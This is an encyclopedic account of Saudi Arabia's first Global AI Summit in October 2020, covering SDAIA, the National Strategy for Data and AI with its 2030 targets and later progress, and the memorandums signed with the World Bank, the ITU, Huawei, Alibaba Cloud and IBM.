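# The First Global AI Summit, Riyadh, October 2020

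## How the summit came about and what took place

The first Global AI Summit was a two-day conference on artificial intelligence (AI) that the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) ran from Riyadh, mainly online, on 21 and 22 October 2020. Its theme was "AI for the Good of Humanity". On the first day, SDAIA launched the National Strategy for Data and AI. According to SDAIA's *Saudi Arabia National Strategy for Data and AI 2020* (2020), around 50 governments had written or begun a national AI strategy in the previous two to three years. Over the two days, SDAIA also announced agreements with the World Bank, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications), Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and IBM. The program also included eight hours of panels and talks, a consultation on a proposed UN advisory body for AI, and the results of two competitions.

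### The organiser

SDAIA was barely a year old at the time of the summit. King Salman created it on 30 August 2019 by a royal order, translated into English in Amlak's *Royal Decrees* (2019). The order tied the authority directly to the Prime Minister and made the Deputy Prime Minister, a post Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman held, chair of its board. It also set up two new bodies under SDAIA, the National Center for AI (NCAI) and the National Data Management Office (NDMO), and attached an existing one, the National Information Center (NIC). The NIC dates from 1979 and had belonged to the Interior Ministry, according to the state encyclopedia Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025).

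A companion order named eight board members besides the chairman. Four held security posts: the interior minister, the national security adviser, and the heads of General Intelligence and State Security. The other four were the ministers of finance, commerce and investment, communications, and economy and planning. On the same day the king made Abdullah Alghamdi director of the NIC, and by October 2019 Alghamdi was speaking publicly as president of SDAIA.

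The summit's official factsheet, *Summit Program*, describes how the three arms divide the work. The NIC runs the government's data infrastructure, cloud services and analytics. The NDMO regulates data, and the NCAI carries out the national AI strategy and builds skills. A single authority under the crown prince therefore holds the state's data and writes the rules for using it. During the pandemic SDAIA also launched the apps Tawakkalna and Tabaud and a secure video service for government meetings, so it had some experience of working remotely when its own conference had to move online.

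Vision 2030, the programme that SDAIA serves, began in 2016 and aims to make the Saudi economy less dependent on oil. In 2020, Saudi Arabia also held the one-year presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The G20 Saudi Secretariat helped to organise the AI summit (Arab News, *Inaugural Global AI Summit opens virtually*, 2020), but the event was separate from the group's regular ministerial meetings. The G20's digital economy ministers met on 22 and 23 July, with human-centred AI on their agenda (G20 Research Group, *G20 Digital Economy Ministers Meet to Examine Digital Technologies*, 2020).

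### From March to October

Alghamdi announced the summit on 28 October 2019 at the Future Investment Initiative, an investors' conference in Riyadh. It was then planned as a large physical event on 30 and 31 March 2020. Saudi Gazette's *Global AI Summit set to draw international focus* (2019) listed the King Abdulaziz International Conference Center and the Ritz-Carlton hotel as venues, and described plans for an exhibition and an "AI Experience Zone" where visitors could try the technology. Government leaders, heads of companies, academics, startups and investors were to attend.

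The pandemic ended that plan, as Sharma explained in *Global AI Summit to be held online due to Covid-19*. On 4 September 2020, Saudi Gazette's *Global AI summit to be held on Oct. 7* (2020) gave the new dates as 7 and 8 October, with all sessions online. Ten days later, the newspaper's *SDAIA launches NEOM innovation challenge* (2020) still gave those dates, but by 29 September its *World's first AI Artathon enters final round* (2020) reported that prizes would be announced at the summit on 22 October. The organisers had postponed the event by two weeks in the second half of September.

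Most of the audience watched the summit remotely. Registration was free, and SDAIA streamed the sessions on the summit's website and five social media platforms. News agency photographs from that week, including a Reuters picture from the opening day, also show guests at the summit in Riyadh. According to King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals (KFUPM, 2020), students gathered at the conference centre for one of the competitions. Saudi Gazette reported that when Alghamdi opened the second summit in 2022, he recalled the first as having taken place between the virtual and real worlds.

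### The programme

Each day ran from 2 to 6 p.m. Riyadh time and covered two of the four tracks. Every track had the same main parts: a panel of 35 to 40 minutes, a 10-minute "vision talk", a 15-minute session on new uses or ideas called "Meet the Disruptors", and a town hall about as long as the panel.

| Track | Panel | Vision talk | Town hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new normal (day 1) | AI for the Good of Humanity in the New Normal | Powering our Common Global Future with AI | AI for Good and For All |
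| AI and government (day 1) | Do this Now: AI Decision-Maker | The AI Government: What it Looks Like and How We Get There | Misuse vs. Missed Use: The Ethics Question |
| Governing AI (day 2) | The G20 and AI: From Principles to Action | Towards an International AI Regime | Unleashing the Power of Collaboration – and Coopetition |
| The future of AI (day 2) | After the Crisis: Building Back Better | A Renewed Vision for AI | We the Cyborgs |

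The first panel brought together ministers, and the factsheet describes it as a world first. The second track covered AI as a tool of the state, first in law, policy-making and company boards, and then in smart cities and transport.

The third track matters most for policy. It opened with a keynote on human-centred AI, and its panel discussed the steps needed to implement the G20 AI Principles, which are non-binding principles for trustworthy AI. A vision talk followed on what the factsheet calls "a central global AI framework", but it had only ten minutes, enough to suggest such a framework but far too little to work one out. Saudipedia's *Global AI Summit* (2025) lists the strategy, the agreements and the prizes among the outcomes, but no joint text from the participating governments.

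The closest thing to international rule-making was a separate online meeting on the second day. *KSA Hosts Discussion on UN Advisory Body for Artificial Intelligence* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2020) describes it as a preliminary discussion of whether the United Nations could form an advisory body to promote reliable, safe and sustainable AI. The idea came from the UN Secretary-General's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, according to the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, and the UN formed the body only in October 2023. Saudipedia says the session was held "to establish an advisory body", which makes an early consultation sound like a founding meeting.

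### What the speakers said

Alghamdi read the opening speech on the crown prince's behalf, and Arab News' *Saudi crown prince calls for global collaboration to unlock benefits of AI* (2020) reported its main points. In the speech, the crown prince called 2020 "an extraordinary year to test the potential of AI" and said the pandemic had widened the digital gap between rich and poor countries. He asked governments to put collaboration before competition and to concentrate on reliable and responsible uses of AI. He also invited "dreamers, innovators, investors and thinkers" to come and work in Saudi Arabia.

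Alghamdi was blunter, saying that AI's promise had set nations competing fiercely for global leadership and that "there has been an overly negative debate on the risks and dangers". He offered the summit as an annual platform for a more positive view, as quoted in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's $20bn bid to lead the world in artificial intelligence* (2020). His regret about the race for leadership sits awkwardly with the strategy he was launching, which aimed to make his own country a global hub for data and AI. In the reported remarks, he did not say which warnings he thought overdone, so anyone worried about AI's dangers has little to respond to.

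Other speakers were less dismissive of the difficulties. Arab News' *Saudi-hosted summit examines how AI can deliver positive social impact* (2020) covers several of them. Fabrizio Hochschild, a special adviser to the UN Secretary-General, said that AI was already changing business and medicine and would become "the lifeblood of our economies and of our social and political lives". Esam Alwagait, director of the NIC, said that 66 of the goals of Vision 2030 were directly linked to AI. He wanted regulation to adapt quickly enough not to hold back innovators and entrepreneurs, but he did not want to open up where a system's trustworthiness or ethics was in doubt. This is a fair description of the regulator's problem, but it leaves open who decides when a system is trustworthy enough, and the article quotes no rule or test from him. SDAIA had adopted Saudi Arabia's own framework of five policies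 on government data, covering matters such as classification, sharing and personal data protection, only the month before.

Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister, gave a medical example, saying that people could photograph their own retina with a smartphone and software could detect early signs of type 2 diabetes. Nasser Al-Nasser, chief executive of the telecoms operator STC, argued that AI depends on having cloud computing and 5G networks in place. He expected 130 million new jobs if education and training kept up, compared with the 73 million that the World Economic Forum forecast would be displaced by 2022.

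Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, was the best-known businessman on the bill. He said that SoftBank's sale of the chip designer Arm to Nvidia would drive growth in computing power. Nussey and Azhar (2020), in *Nvidia deal for Arm will drive computing power growth*, noted that these were his first public comments since the $40 billion deal was announced in September, and that Saudi Arabia, the summit's host, was an anchor investor in SoftBank's $100 billion Vision Fund.

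Advance notices named more speakers, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, Thomas Siebel of the software company C3.ai, the South African communications minister Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams and Omar Al-Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI. The speakers named in these notices and in press reports, perhaps a third of the full list, are ministers, officials of international bodies, executives, investors and one university president. None is described there as representing a civil-society group, which is a gap in an event billed as a discussion of AI for all of humanity.

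### Attendance

All the attendance figures come from the organisers or Saudi state media, and they measure different things. Alghamdi held a press conference two days before the opening, and Arab News' *Saudi Arabia to launch national strategy at AI summit* (2020) reported 141 participating countries, 51 experts and 7,375 registered delegates at that stage. After the close, Mishari Almishari, deputy director of the NIC, said that more than 12,000 people had attended online and more than 60 speakers had taken part, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia signs MoUs with IBM, Alibaba and Huawei on AI* (2020).

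The jump from 7,375 to 12,000 may reflect late registrations. The higher figure may also include people who opened a public stream for a few minutes, since Almishari did not explain how SDAIA had counted. The figure of 141 countries most likely describes where registered viewers lived. The speakers came from only 20 countries, according to Saudipedia, and nothing suggests that 141 governments sent delegations. Saudipedia's total of thirty sessions is close to the 29 timed items in the published programme, but fewer than twenty of those are talks or discussions. The rest are welcomes, five-minute "reflections" and closing remarks.

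### The two competitions

The AI Artathon paired artists with programmers to make art with machine learning. It began with a hackathon weekend in Riyadh in January 2020, before the pandemic shutdowns. More than 2,000 people from over 50 countries applied and 300 took part, from whom the judges picked 20 teams for further training. A team called "Museum of GANs" won first place. Its name refers to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The team sorted well-known portraits by the emotion they express and used the collection to generate new works, according to Saudi Gazette's *'Museum of GANs' emerges winner in inaugural AI Artathon* (2020). The top three teams shared about $147,000.

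The NEOM Challenge asked students at Saudi universities to propose uses of AI in NEOM, the new city that Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea coast. More than 400 students from 39 universities entered. Nine teams shared over 500,000 riyals (about $133,000) across three tracks: energy, entertainment and transport. A team from King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals won the energy track with a project called SHAMS. Saudi Gazette's *SDAIA announces 'NEOM Challenge' winners* (2020) lists other winning entries, including a system for detecting oil leaks, a drone delivery service and a project for managing vehicle fleets.

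## The National Strategy for Data and AI and its 2030 targets

Alghamdi launched SDAIA's 32-page *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) on the first day of the summit. Its slogan is "Where the best of Data & AI is made reality". SDAIA based its case on advantages the country already had: a state with money to invest, a young population, new cities such as NEOM where companies could try out untested technology, and government data held centrally by the NIC. But it expected a shortage of skilled people, because governments and companies everywhere were competing for the same data scientists and programmers.

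### Stages, initiatives and sectors

SDAIA's long-term plan had three stages. Until 2025, data and AI would serve the national priorities of Vision 2030. By 2030, Saudi Arabia would build strengths in a few niche fields. After 2030, it would become one of the leading economies that use and export data and AI. SDAIA left this last stage to a new strategy, to follow in 2030 or later.

The publicity gave an earlier date than the strategy document. In a press release distributed by Business Wire (2020), SDAIA promised that the strategy "will make the country a global leader in Artificial Intelligence by 2030". Arab News' *Saudi Arabia launches strategy to become global AI leader* (2020) gave the same year. Readers who know only the headlines will therefore expect more by 2030 than the document promises.

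SDAIA planned to write the strategy in 2020, test its initiatives in 2021, start more of them in 2022 and 2023, and speed them up across the country in 2024 and 2025. The document has no execution phases after 2025, though the targets fall due five years later.

The work itself falls under six "dimensions", each with an objective and between one and four streams of initiatives, 15 in all.

| Dimension | Objective | Initiative streams |
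|---|---|---|
| Ambition | Become a global hub for data and AI | A global agenda of events and partnerships |
| Skills | Secure a steady supply of local talent | Basic literacy; specialists; experts |
| Policies and regulations | Pass welcoming laws for businesses and skilled people | Regulatory framework; incentives for companies; incentives for foreign talent |
| Investment | Attract stable funding for promising projects | Investment funds; support for investors |
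| Research and innovation | Strengthen leading institutions | Research excellence; test sites in new cities |
| Ecosystem | Spread the use of data and AI | Sector strategies; shared AI platforms; smart cities; chief data officers in government |

The summit is in the first row, so the event that launched the strategy was also one of its initiatives. The document gives no budget for any of the 15 streams.

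SDAIA also chose five priority sectors: education, government, healthcare, energy and mobility. In education it wanted to match teaching to the needs of the labour market, and in healthcare to widen access, improve prevention and cope with growing demand. The energy aims covered capacity, efficiency and related industries. For mobility, SDAIA hoped to build a regional hub and make city traffic safer. It left the detail to separate sector plans.

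### The plan for regulation and open data

On regulation, SDAIA promised "the most welcoming legislation for Data & AI businesses and talents". It planned flexible and stable rules, an incentive package for foreign companies and immigration policies to attract skilled workers. In the same passage, it promised guidelines on the ethical use of AI and standards for data protection and privacy, arguing that both society and investors need a stable framework. This argument is sensible where their interests align, but the document offers no way to settle conflicts between them, such as over a profitable system that invades people's privacy.

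The plan for open data is more concrete. SDAIA wanted agencies to publish all government data by default, unless publication compromised security, data protection or privacy. Between 2020 and 2025, agencies would first collect data in a standard, readable format. Selected ministries would then publish initial datasets to test whether anyone used them. From 2025, the policy would extend to the whole government.

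SDAIA expected this to help startups and to let the public see how the government makes decisions. Its effect depends on how broadly officials interpret the exceptions. "Security" can cover a lot, and the document names no independent body to review a refusal to publish.

### The nine targets

SDAIA said it would track progress with a wide range of indicators, and published nine targets for 2030 as highlights.

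| Target for 2030 | What the document leaves open |
|---|---|
| About 40% of the total workforce trained in basic data and AI literacy | How long or demanding the training must be |
| About 15,000 local data and AI specialists in the workforce | Which degrees and jobs qualify |
| About 5,000 data and AI experts | How to tell an expert from a specialist in practice |
| Top 10 countries in open data | Which index |
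| "High maturity" of legislation | Any scale or test |
| About SAR 30 billion of cumulative foreign direct investment (FDI) | The starting year, and what counts as data and AI |
| About SAR 45 billion of cumulative local investment | The same, and how much may come from the state |
| Top 20 countries in peer-reviewed data and AI publications | Whether to count papers, citations or papers per person |
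| About 300 data and AI startups | Whether firms that have closed still count |

Launch-day headlines combined some of these figures. Arab News reported a goal of 20,000 data and AI specialists, the sum of 15,000 specialists and 5,000 experts. It also reported more than $20 billion of investment. The SAR 30 billion in foreign investment and SAR 45 billion in domestic investment total SAR 75 billion, or $20 billion at 3.75 riyals to the dollar.

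SDAIA defined experts as people committed to innovation, and specialists as graduates in the field who could potentially support its development. A country can produce specialists much faster than experts. Foreign investment depends on the judgement of outsiders, whereas the Saudi government can supply much of the local investment itself, since SDAIA counted public money towards it. SDAIA described the investment total more cautiously than the headlines did, writing that the country "could aim at an estimated 75 Bn SAR" if its policies and regulations proved attractive.

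The list omits the well-known aim of placing Saudi Arabia among the top 15 countries in AI. Argaam's *Saudi Arabia rolls out national strategy for data, artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that Alghamdi said at the launch that the strategy would achieve this, but it does not name an index for the ranking. The aim may come from the wider set of indicators that SDAIA did not publish.

Most of the nine targets are measurable in principle. Anyone can count people, riyals and companies once definitions are agreed, and the two ranking targets need only a named source. But the government could declare that legislation had reached "high maturity" at any time, and nobody could disprove it. The document also gives no 2020 baselines for the number of specialists, startups or publications, so reaching a target will not show how much the strategy contributed.

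### Whether the strategy is still in force

SDAIA does not appear to have replaced the strategy or publicly revised its targets. In December 2026 the OECD's online list *AI initiatives from Saudi Arabia* still gave the 2020 document as the country's national strategy. In Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services*, Abdullah Al-Khodairi, who runs SDAIA's strategy management office, credited the strategy with setting "a clear national direction for AI". Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia's mission to become a global AI hub* (2025) still gave 20,000 specialists by 2030 as a current goal.

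### Progress on skills

By June 2026, SDAIA's training programmes had reached 1,563,983 citizens, according to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Leads Development Drive to Empower National Capabilities in Data and AI*. Less than 1% of them (14,495) were specialists and experts. Most of the others trained through SAMAI, a programme to teach a million Saudis the basics of AI.

SAMAI, an awareness and training programme, had 424,000 participants in late July 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *Over 424,000 Saudis enroll in AI training as SDAIA scales national transformation* (2025). By 9 November it had passed a million, according to the Saudi Ministry of Education's *A National Celebration*. Nearly 600,000 people joined in about fifteen weeks, which suggests a short course. The ministry wrote in one place that SAMAI had trained and certified more than a million citizens, but in another only that more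 than a million had registered. The later official total of 1.1 million, in Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia launches SAMAI 2 workforce AI initiative*, again refers to people with training and certificates. The second round, SAMAI 2, is for the staff of 11 ministries.

This training counts towards the literacy target of about 40% of the workforce, which still looks distant. SDAIA's spokesman, Majed Al-Shehri, said the first million made up 9% of the working-age population, according to Saudi Gazette. That implies a working-age population of about 11 million, so reaching 40% would mean training about 4.4 million people. Only 70% of SAMAI's participants had jobs, and the rest were students. Even if all 1.56 million people trained by June 2026 counted, they would make up only about 14% of the working-age population.

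These percentages are rough, because the target refers to the total workforce and Al-Shehri used the working-age population. The workforce also includes millions of foreigners, whom a programme for citizens does not reach. But SDAIA's figures leave out people who learned about AI from an employer, at university or by themselves. Arab News' *Saudi AI tool adoption more than doubles to 45.2%* (2026) cites the government's Saudi Internet Report, which found that 45.2% of internet users in the country used AI tools in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Such wide use makes a target for basic literacy, written two years before ChatGPT, less informative than it was, although using a chatbot is not the same as training.

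The official totals are also hard to reconcile. SDAIA had trained 779,000 citizens by the end of 2024, according to the Vision 2030 report cited in Middle East AI News' *SDAIA trains 779,000 in data & AI skills*. Adding SAMAI's 1.1 million for 2025 gives almost 1.9 million, over 300,000 more than the total for June 2026. Some people probably took more than one course and were counted only once in the later figure. The two totals may also cover different programmes.

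For advanced skills, the 2024 figures are more useful than the newer ones because they count specialists separately from scientists and experts. SDAIA had trained 9,775 specialists by then, about two-thirds of the target of 15,000, but only 260 scientists and experts, about 5% of the target of 5,000. The June 2026 figure of 14,495 combines the two groups. It is 4,460 higher than the combined total for 2024, and at that pace SDAIA would pass the headline goal of 20,000 in 2028. It could do so with very few scientists and experts, badly missing the target for that group.

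The target is for specialists in the workforce, but SDAIA reports how many people it has trained, not how many now work in the field. SDAIA also does not train everyone who might qualify. According to Arab News, more than 38,000 students graduated in AI-related subjects, including computer science and engineering, between 2019 and 2023. If every such graduate counts as a specialist, the country has had more than 15,000 specialists for years, but under a stricter definition it could still be well short of that number.

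### Progress on investment and startups

The closest official figure for investment comes from *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026), in which the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) reports investments of more than SAR 56.2 billion in data centres and digital infrastructure. This amount is not comparable with the SAR 75 billion, because much digital infrastructure has little to do with AI and the ministry's figure may leave out money for AI companies and research. The ministry also does not separate foreign from local investment, so neither target can be checked.

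Some of the money has clearly produced more data centre capacity. According to MCIT, the electricity Saudi data centres can use rose from 68 megawatts in 2021 to 467 in the first quarter of 2026.

Other figures are harder to use. Trends MENA, a business news site, put government investment in AI and data centres at more than $20.7 billion, which would exceed the $20 billion target even without private investment. It gave no breakdown, and its figure is well above the ministry's. Arab News reported that Saudi Arabia secured $1.79 billion in AI funding in February 2025 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. Funding announced at conferences can take years to be spent, and some of it is never spent.

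The foreign investment target is the better test of whether outsiders believe in the plan, and it is demanding. Saudi Arabia's total stock of FDI, in all sectors, was SAR 293.3 billion in 2025, according to Arab News' *Saudi annual Vision 2030 report shows most indicators achieve targets*. The target of SAR 30 billion for data and AI alone equals about a tenth of that. The best outside evidence is the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, which places the country among the top 10 for private AI investment, according to MCIT's *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026). This is encouraging, but private investment includes Saudi money, so the ranking does not show how much came from abroad.

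Neither of the ministry's two statements includes a count of AI startups to compare with the target of 300. Such a count would also need a definition of "AI startup", since by 2026 a large share of new software companies could reasonably call themselves AI companies.

### Progress on open data, publications and legislation

The two MCIT statements list many international rankings, but none for open data. The closest is second place in the World Bank's 2025 GovTech Maturity Index, which measures how far governments have moved their work and services online. MCIT also says that the World Bank praised an SDAIA platform that connects the data of more than 60 government entities, which helps officials share data with each other. SDAIA planned to extend open data by default across government from 2025, which means letting the public see the data too. Good results in sharing data within government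 do not show progress on opening it to the public.

The strategy's target for publications is a place in the top 20 for peer-reviewed papers. The nearest measure is the research score in the Global AI Index, a comparison of 83 countries by the British company Tortoise Media. Saudi Arabia came 42nd for research in 2024, according to Eye of Riyadh's *Saudi Arabia ranks 14th in Global AI Index, 1st in Arab world* (2024). Research covers more than papers, but a country already in the top 20 for papers would be unlikely to come 42nd for research unless its papers had little influence or its other results were poor.

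Saudi Arabia has written more rules since 2020, including a data protection law, AI ethics principles in 2022 and a Responsible AI Policy in 2026. SDAIA never defined "high maturity", so whether these rules amount to it is a matter of opinion.

### The top-15 aim

By at least one measure, Saudi Arabia has achieved the aim that Alghamdi added at the launch. It ranked 14th in the 2024 Global AI Index, up from 31st, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia leads world in public sector AI adoption*. MCIT was still citing that ranking in August 2026.

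The index uses 122 indicators in seven categories, and the Saudi results vary widely between them.

| Category | Saudi rank, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Government strategy | 1 |
| Commercial ecosystem | 7 |
| Development | 26 |
| Infrastructure | 29 |
| Operating environment | 41 |
| Research | 42 |
| Talent | 60 |

Saudi Arabia did best on government plans and commercial activity, and worst on skilled people and research. A national strategy with high-level backing directly helps the score for government plans, so the overall position partly reflects the plan's existence rather than its results. But that score probably explains little of the rise from 31st, since the country already ranked first for government strategy before the rise. The low rank for talent fits the small number of experts in SDAIA's own figures for the same year.

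Officials and newspapers have since reported higher rankings, but these cover narrower subjects. *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th worldwide in AI sector growth, leads Arab nations* (Arab News, 2025) reports a ranking for growth, which is easier to achieve from a low starting point. Saudi Gazette reported that Stanford University's 2025 AI Index ranked the country third for language models and for growth in AI employment.

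MCIT also claims third place in the world for the share of specialised AI talent, without naming the index. That is hard to reconcile with the country's 60th place for talent in 2024. The World Bank counted Saudi Arabia among the economies with the highest net inflows of AI workers in 2025, measured per 10,000 LinkedIn members. Recent arrivals could explain some of the improvement, though a different definition of talent probably explains more.

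## The agreements with the World Bank, the ITU, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and IBM

SDAIA announced its partnership with the World Bank on the first day of the summit. Memorandums of understanding (MoUs) with the ITU, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and IBM followed on the second day. An MoU is a signed statement of intent to cooperate, usually without a budget or binding obligations. None of the five announcements included a sum of money or a deadline.

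At least one Saudi official seems to have considered the company deals preliminary. On the day of the signings, Almishari of the NIC told Arab News that the parties needed "clear work procedures before we reach the phase of agreements". The value of the MoUs therefore depends mostly on what the parties did next.

### The World Bank

The World Bank and SDAIA promised to help developing countries write their own AI policies, starting in Africa. Alwagait of the NIC announced the partnership on 21 October with Makhtar Diop, the Bank's vice president for infrastructure. According to their press release, carried by the Italian news agency ANSA, the partners would study each country's readiness for AI, identify gaps and suggest policies. They had in mind uses of AI in public services, energy, agriculture, transport, education and health.

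According to the release, AI could add $15 trillion to the world economy before 2030, but many developing countries lacked the technical means to share in the gain. Diop added that neglecting AI's risks could leave "millions, if not billions, even further behind". He wanted safeguards for privacy, inclusion and unbiased algorithms. His view was more worried than Alghamdi's at the same summit.

The partners did not name any African countries or say how many studies they would carry out. Alwagait offered "skills and resources" that Saudi Arabia had gained by developing its own AI policies, but SDAIA was too new to have much tested experience. The Bank was already helping developing countries prepare for AI, so it would probably have had to supply most of the expertise.

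In the clearest later step, SDAIA announced at the second Global AI Summit in September 2022 that it would join the World Bank's Digital Development Partnership, according to a press release on Zawya. The Bank set up the partnership in 2016 to help developing countries use digital technology, and Saudi Arabia was to contribute to its fund, according to Arab News' *Saudi PPP deal to enhance digital economy in MENA region*. SDAIA said it would help countries design national digital strategies and help finance data and AI technologies.

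That purpose closely matches the 2020 promise. But SDAIA's announcement did not mention the earlier agreement, Africa or readiness studies, so the membership may have been a separate decision. The following year, SDAIA and the Bank discussed SDAIA's work on the partnership's council and the strategy for its next phase, according to the Australian news agency AAP. Several donors pay into the fund, which makes it hard to trace Saudi money to a particular country or study.

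The World Bank has also provided technical assistance to Saudi digital authorities, including SDAIA, since 2019, according to its *Estimating the economic impacts of AI in Saudi Arabia*. This work began before the summit and serves Saudi users, so it is not a result of the 2020 partnership.

By 2026 the Bank was at least presenting SDAIA's data-sharing platform to others as a model, according to MCIT. Agencies can combine data on the platform while each keeps its records in its own system. Presenting it as a model comes close to Alwagait's idea of sharing Saudi experience, although describing a platform in a report is much less than helping another government build one.

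### The International Telecommunication Union

Alghamdi and Houlin Zhao, then secretary-general of the ITU, announced their MoU in an online ceremony on 22 October. Saudi Arabia would support the ITU in projects that used AI for sustainable development. According to the press release (Business Wire, 2020), the projects "could potentially include" an "AI Readiness Landscape Framework", which would describe countries' AI policies, progress and best practices.

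Alghamdi said such a framework was needed because no official one existed to support countries' readiness for AI. In the same remarks, quoted in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia announces collaboration with ITU to support global AI cooperation* (2020), he said that the ITU would in turn share best practices with Saudi Arabia, including ways to support startups.

The ITU and SDAIA made a firmer agreement at the second summit in September 2022. The ITU would develop readiness frameworks for fields such as health and smart mobility, and SDAIA would provide funding, according to their announcement on Zawya. They did not disclose the amount.

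They launched the first version in Riyadh in September 2024, at the third summit. For the ITU's *AI Ready* (2024), researchers examined 30 uses of AI in areas such as traffic safety, farming, healthcare and disaster prevention, and asked what each one needed in order to work. They arrived at six factors:

- open data
- access to research
- infrastructure for deployment
- technical standards that build trust
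- open-source software
- "sandboxes", or controlled settings for experiments

One example is a system for detecting disease in wheat. It needs cameras 30 to 50 centimetres from the plants across the whole field, so a farm with good software may still be unable to afford the equipment. Such detail is useful to someone planning a project, but it is quite different from the survey of national AI policies that SDAIA and the ITU had suggested in 2020. Government policy is not among the six factors.

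The ITU and Saudi Arabia launched the next stage, a trial called a "Plugfest", at the 2024 summit. Teams from different regions brought AI projects to test the six factors in practice, and some received free cloud computing. The ITU also recruited 88 experts from 38 countries to advise on the work.

The second version, the ITU's *AI Ready* (2026), came out in January 2026. Its basic framework covers data, digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and, once again, AI policy. Under this framework, the ITU set out 13 more detailed dimensions drawn from the trial projects and expert advice.

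The ITU also designed a toolkit that would let governments, companies and charities assess themselves. Users would supply reports and data, and the software would describe their current position, point out gaps and recommend improvements. Users could give more weight to whatever mattered most to them, such as protecting jobs. This makes sense for a self-assessment, but countries could choose weights that raise their scores. The ITU responds that any ranking based on such scores would require the weights to be public, along with results from the standard model.

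Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases Saudi Efforts in Advancing the Global AI Readiness Measurement Framework* reports that SDAIA and the ITU unveiled the "final version" of the framework in 2024. But the ITU labelled its January 2026 version an "Interim Report" and described the study as still evolving. It planned to start trials of the toolkit in July 2026 and to compare its framework with others only after the first round of self-assessments.

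On 7 July 2026 the ITU launched its AI for Good Lab, which will offer governments readiness assessments and policy toolkits (ITU, 2026). According to an ITU briefing for member states (ITU, 2026), the readiness framework has involved four workshops, more than 40 countries and three reports. These figures show that the project is active, but not whether any government has changed a policy or budget because of it.

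Saudi Arabia helped to fund the work, and both versions thank the country for its support. Two SDAIA employees are among the contributors to the second version. In the introduction to the first, the opening example of open data is the Saudi government's own portal. Readers should know about the funding when the funder appears as a good example, though none of this makes the analysis wrong.

It is less clear whether the framework counts as a result of the first summit, since officials date it from the second. Rehab Alarfaj, who manages SDAIA's strategic partnerships, told a meeting in Geneva in July 2025 that the work began with an MoU in 2022, according to CUTS International's *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 03* (2025). Another SDAIA official, Marwa Alfattani, gave the same starting date at a workshop in Johannesburg. The ITU's *Are you AI ready?* (2024) also names the 2022 agreement as the framework's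 precursor.

But the 2020 MoU had the same two parties and proposed a framework with almost the same name. Most likely, the idea dates from 2020, and the commitment and money to carry it out came two years later. If so, the first summit deserves some credit for the framework, though less than the second.

### Huawei

Majid Altuwaijri, head of the NCAI, and Charles Yang, Huawei's president for the Middle East, announced the Huawei MoU on 22 October. According to the press release on Zawya (2020), Huawei agreed to help the NCAI train Saudi engineers and students and to work on Arabic-language AI. The two sides agreed only to "explore" a platform for adapting technology to local needs and a separate training programme for university students, researchers and developers.

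Huawei (2020) described the deal more confidently, as a partnership to launch a National AI Capability Development Program. The programme would also help Saudi public bodies, companies and research institutes to find "suitable technology partners". This role would give Huawei a conflict of interest, since it sells AI systems itself and used the same announcement to advertise its experience from 500 AI projects.

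The language work had a clearer purpose. Altuwaijri said that nearly 400 million people speak Arabic but AI serves them poorly (Sharma, *Saudi Arabia signs deals with IBM, Alibaba and Huawei*). He wanted Saudi and Huawei researchers to develop tools for Arabic, including character recognition, which turns images of writing into text a computer can process. According to China Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Huawei sign deal to develop Arabic-specific AI* (2020), he also said that work on spoken and written Arabic had already started. The MoU may therefore have made an existing project public.

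Yang told the summit that Huawei would invest $100 billion in 5G, AI and cloud computing over the next five years. This was the company's total planned spending on those technologies, not a promise to Saudi Arabia.

It is unclear how much of the plan the partners carried out. They set no number of trainees and named no product that Huawei had to deliver. SDAIA has since trained many people, but its national totals cover many programmes and do not list Huawei's share separately. A later Arabic AI system would not necessarily have come from the work with Huawei, since SDAIA wanted to develop Arabic tools with its other partners too.

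### Alibaba Cloud

Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, agreed to work with SDAIA on smart cities. The partners would use Alibaba Cloud's AI platform to manage city services and develop new systems for safety and security, transport, urban planning, energy, education and health, according to the press release on Zawya (2020). Arab News reported that the project would draw on advances in several Chinese cities.

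Alghamdi said that Riyadh was already well on its way to becoming a smart city and that the partnership would speed up the change elsewhere. He called city data "a national asset". A government that wants to improve traffic management or energy use has good reason to combine data from different services. The same data can also reveal where people go and what they do, so including security systems is more sensitive than including the other items on the list.

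The press release did not specify which cities would take part, what the security systems would do, or whether Alibaba Cloud would have access to residents' data. These terms would determine how useful the project was and how much it threatened privacy. A contract would normally settle them, but the MoU did not.

The MoU is also so broad that its results are hard to judge. Almost any later sale of cloud services to a Saudi city would fit its description, whether or not the 2020 agreement contributed to it. A contract or project report that named the MoU would be much better evidence.

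### IBM

SDAIA wanted IBM's help with training and with developing what it called "real use cases" of AI in health, energy and other sectors. Altuwaijri said some of SDAIA's best people would work closely with IBM researchers. The partners did not publicly describe a particular hospital system or energy project, so the MoU was about as open-ended as those with the two Chinese companies.

Ritika Gunnar, an IBM vice president, called the MoU "just an extension of our already strong ties with the kingdom", Sharma reported. Gunnar said IBM would support the national strategy with its products and promote awareness of AI and education.

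SDAIA and IBM announced a specific project two years later, at the second summit. On 13 September 2022 they signed an agreement on using AI in industry and in carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the atmosphere. According to IBM (2022), the first project, with the Saudi energy ministry, was to detect and map carbon emissions across the country and eventually reduce them.

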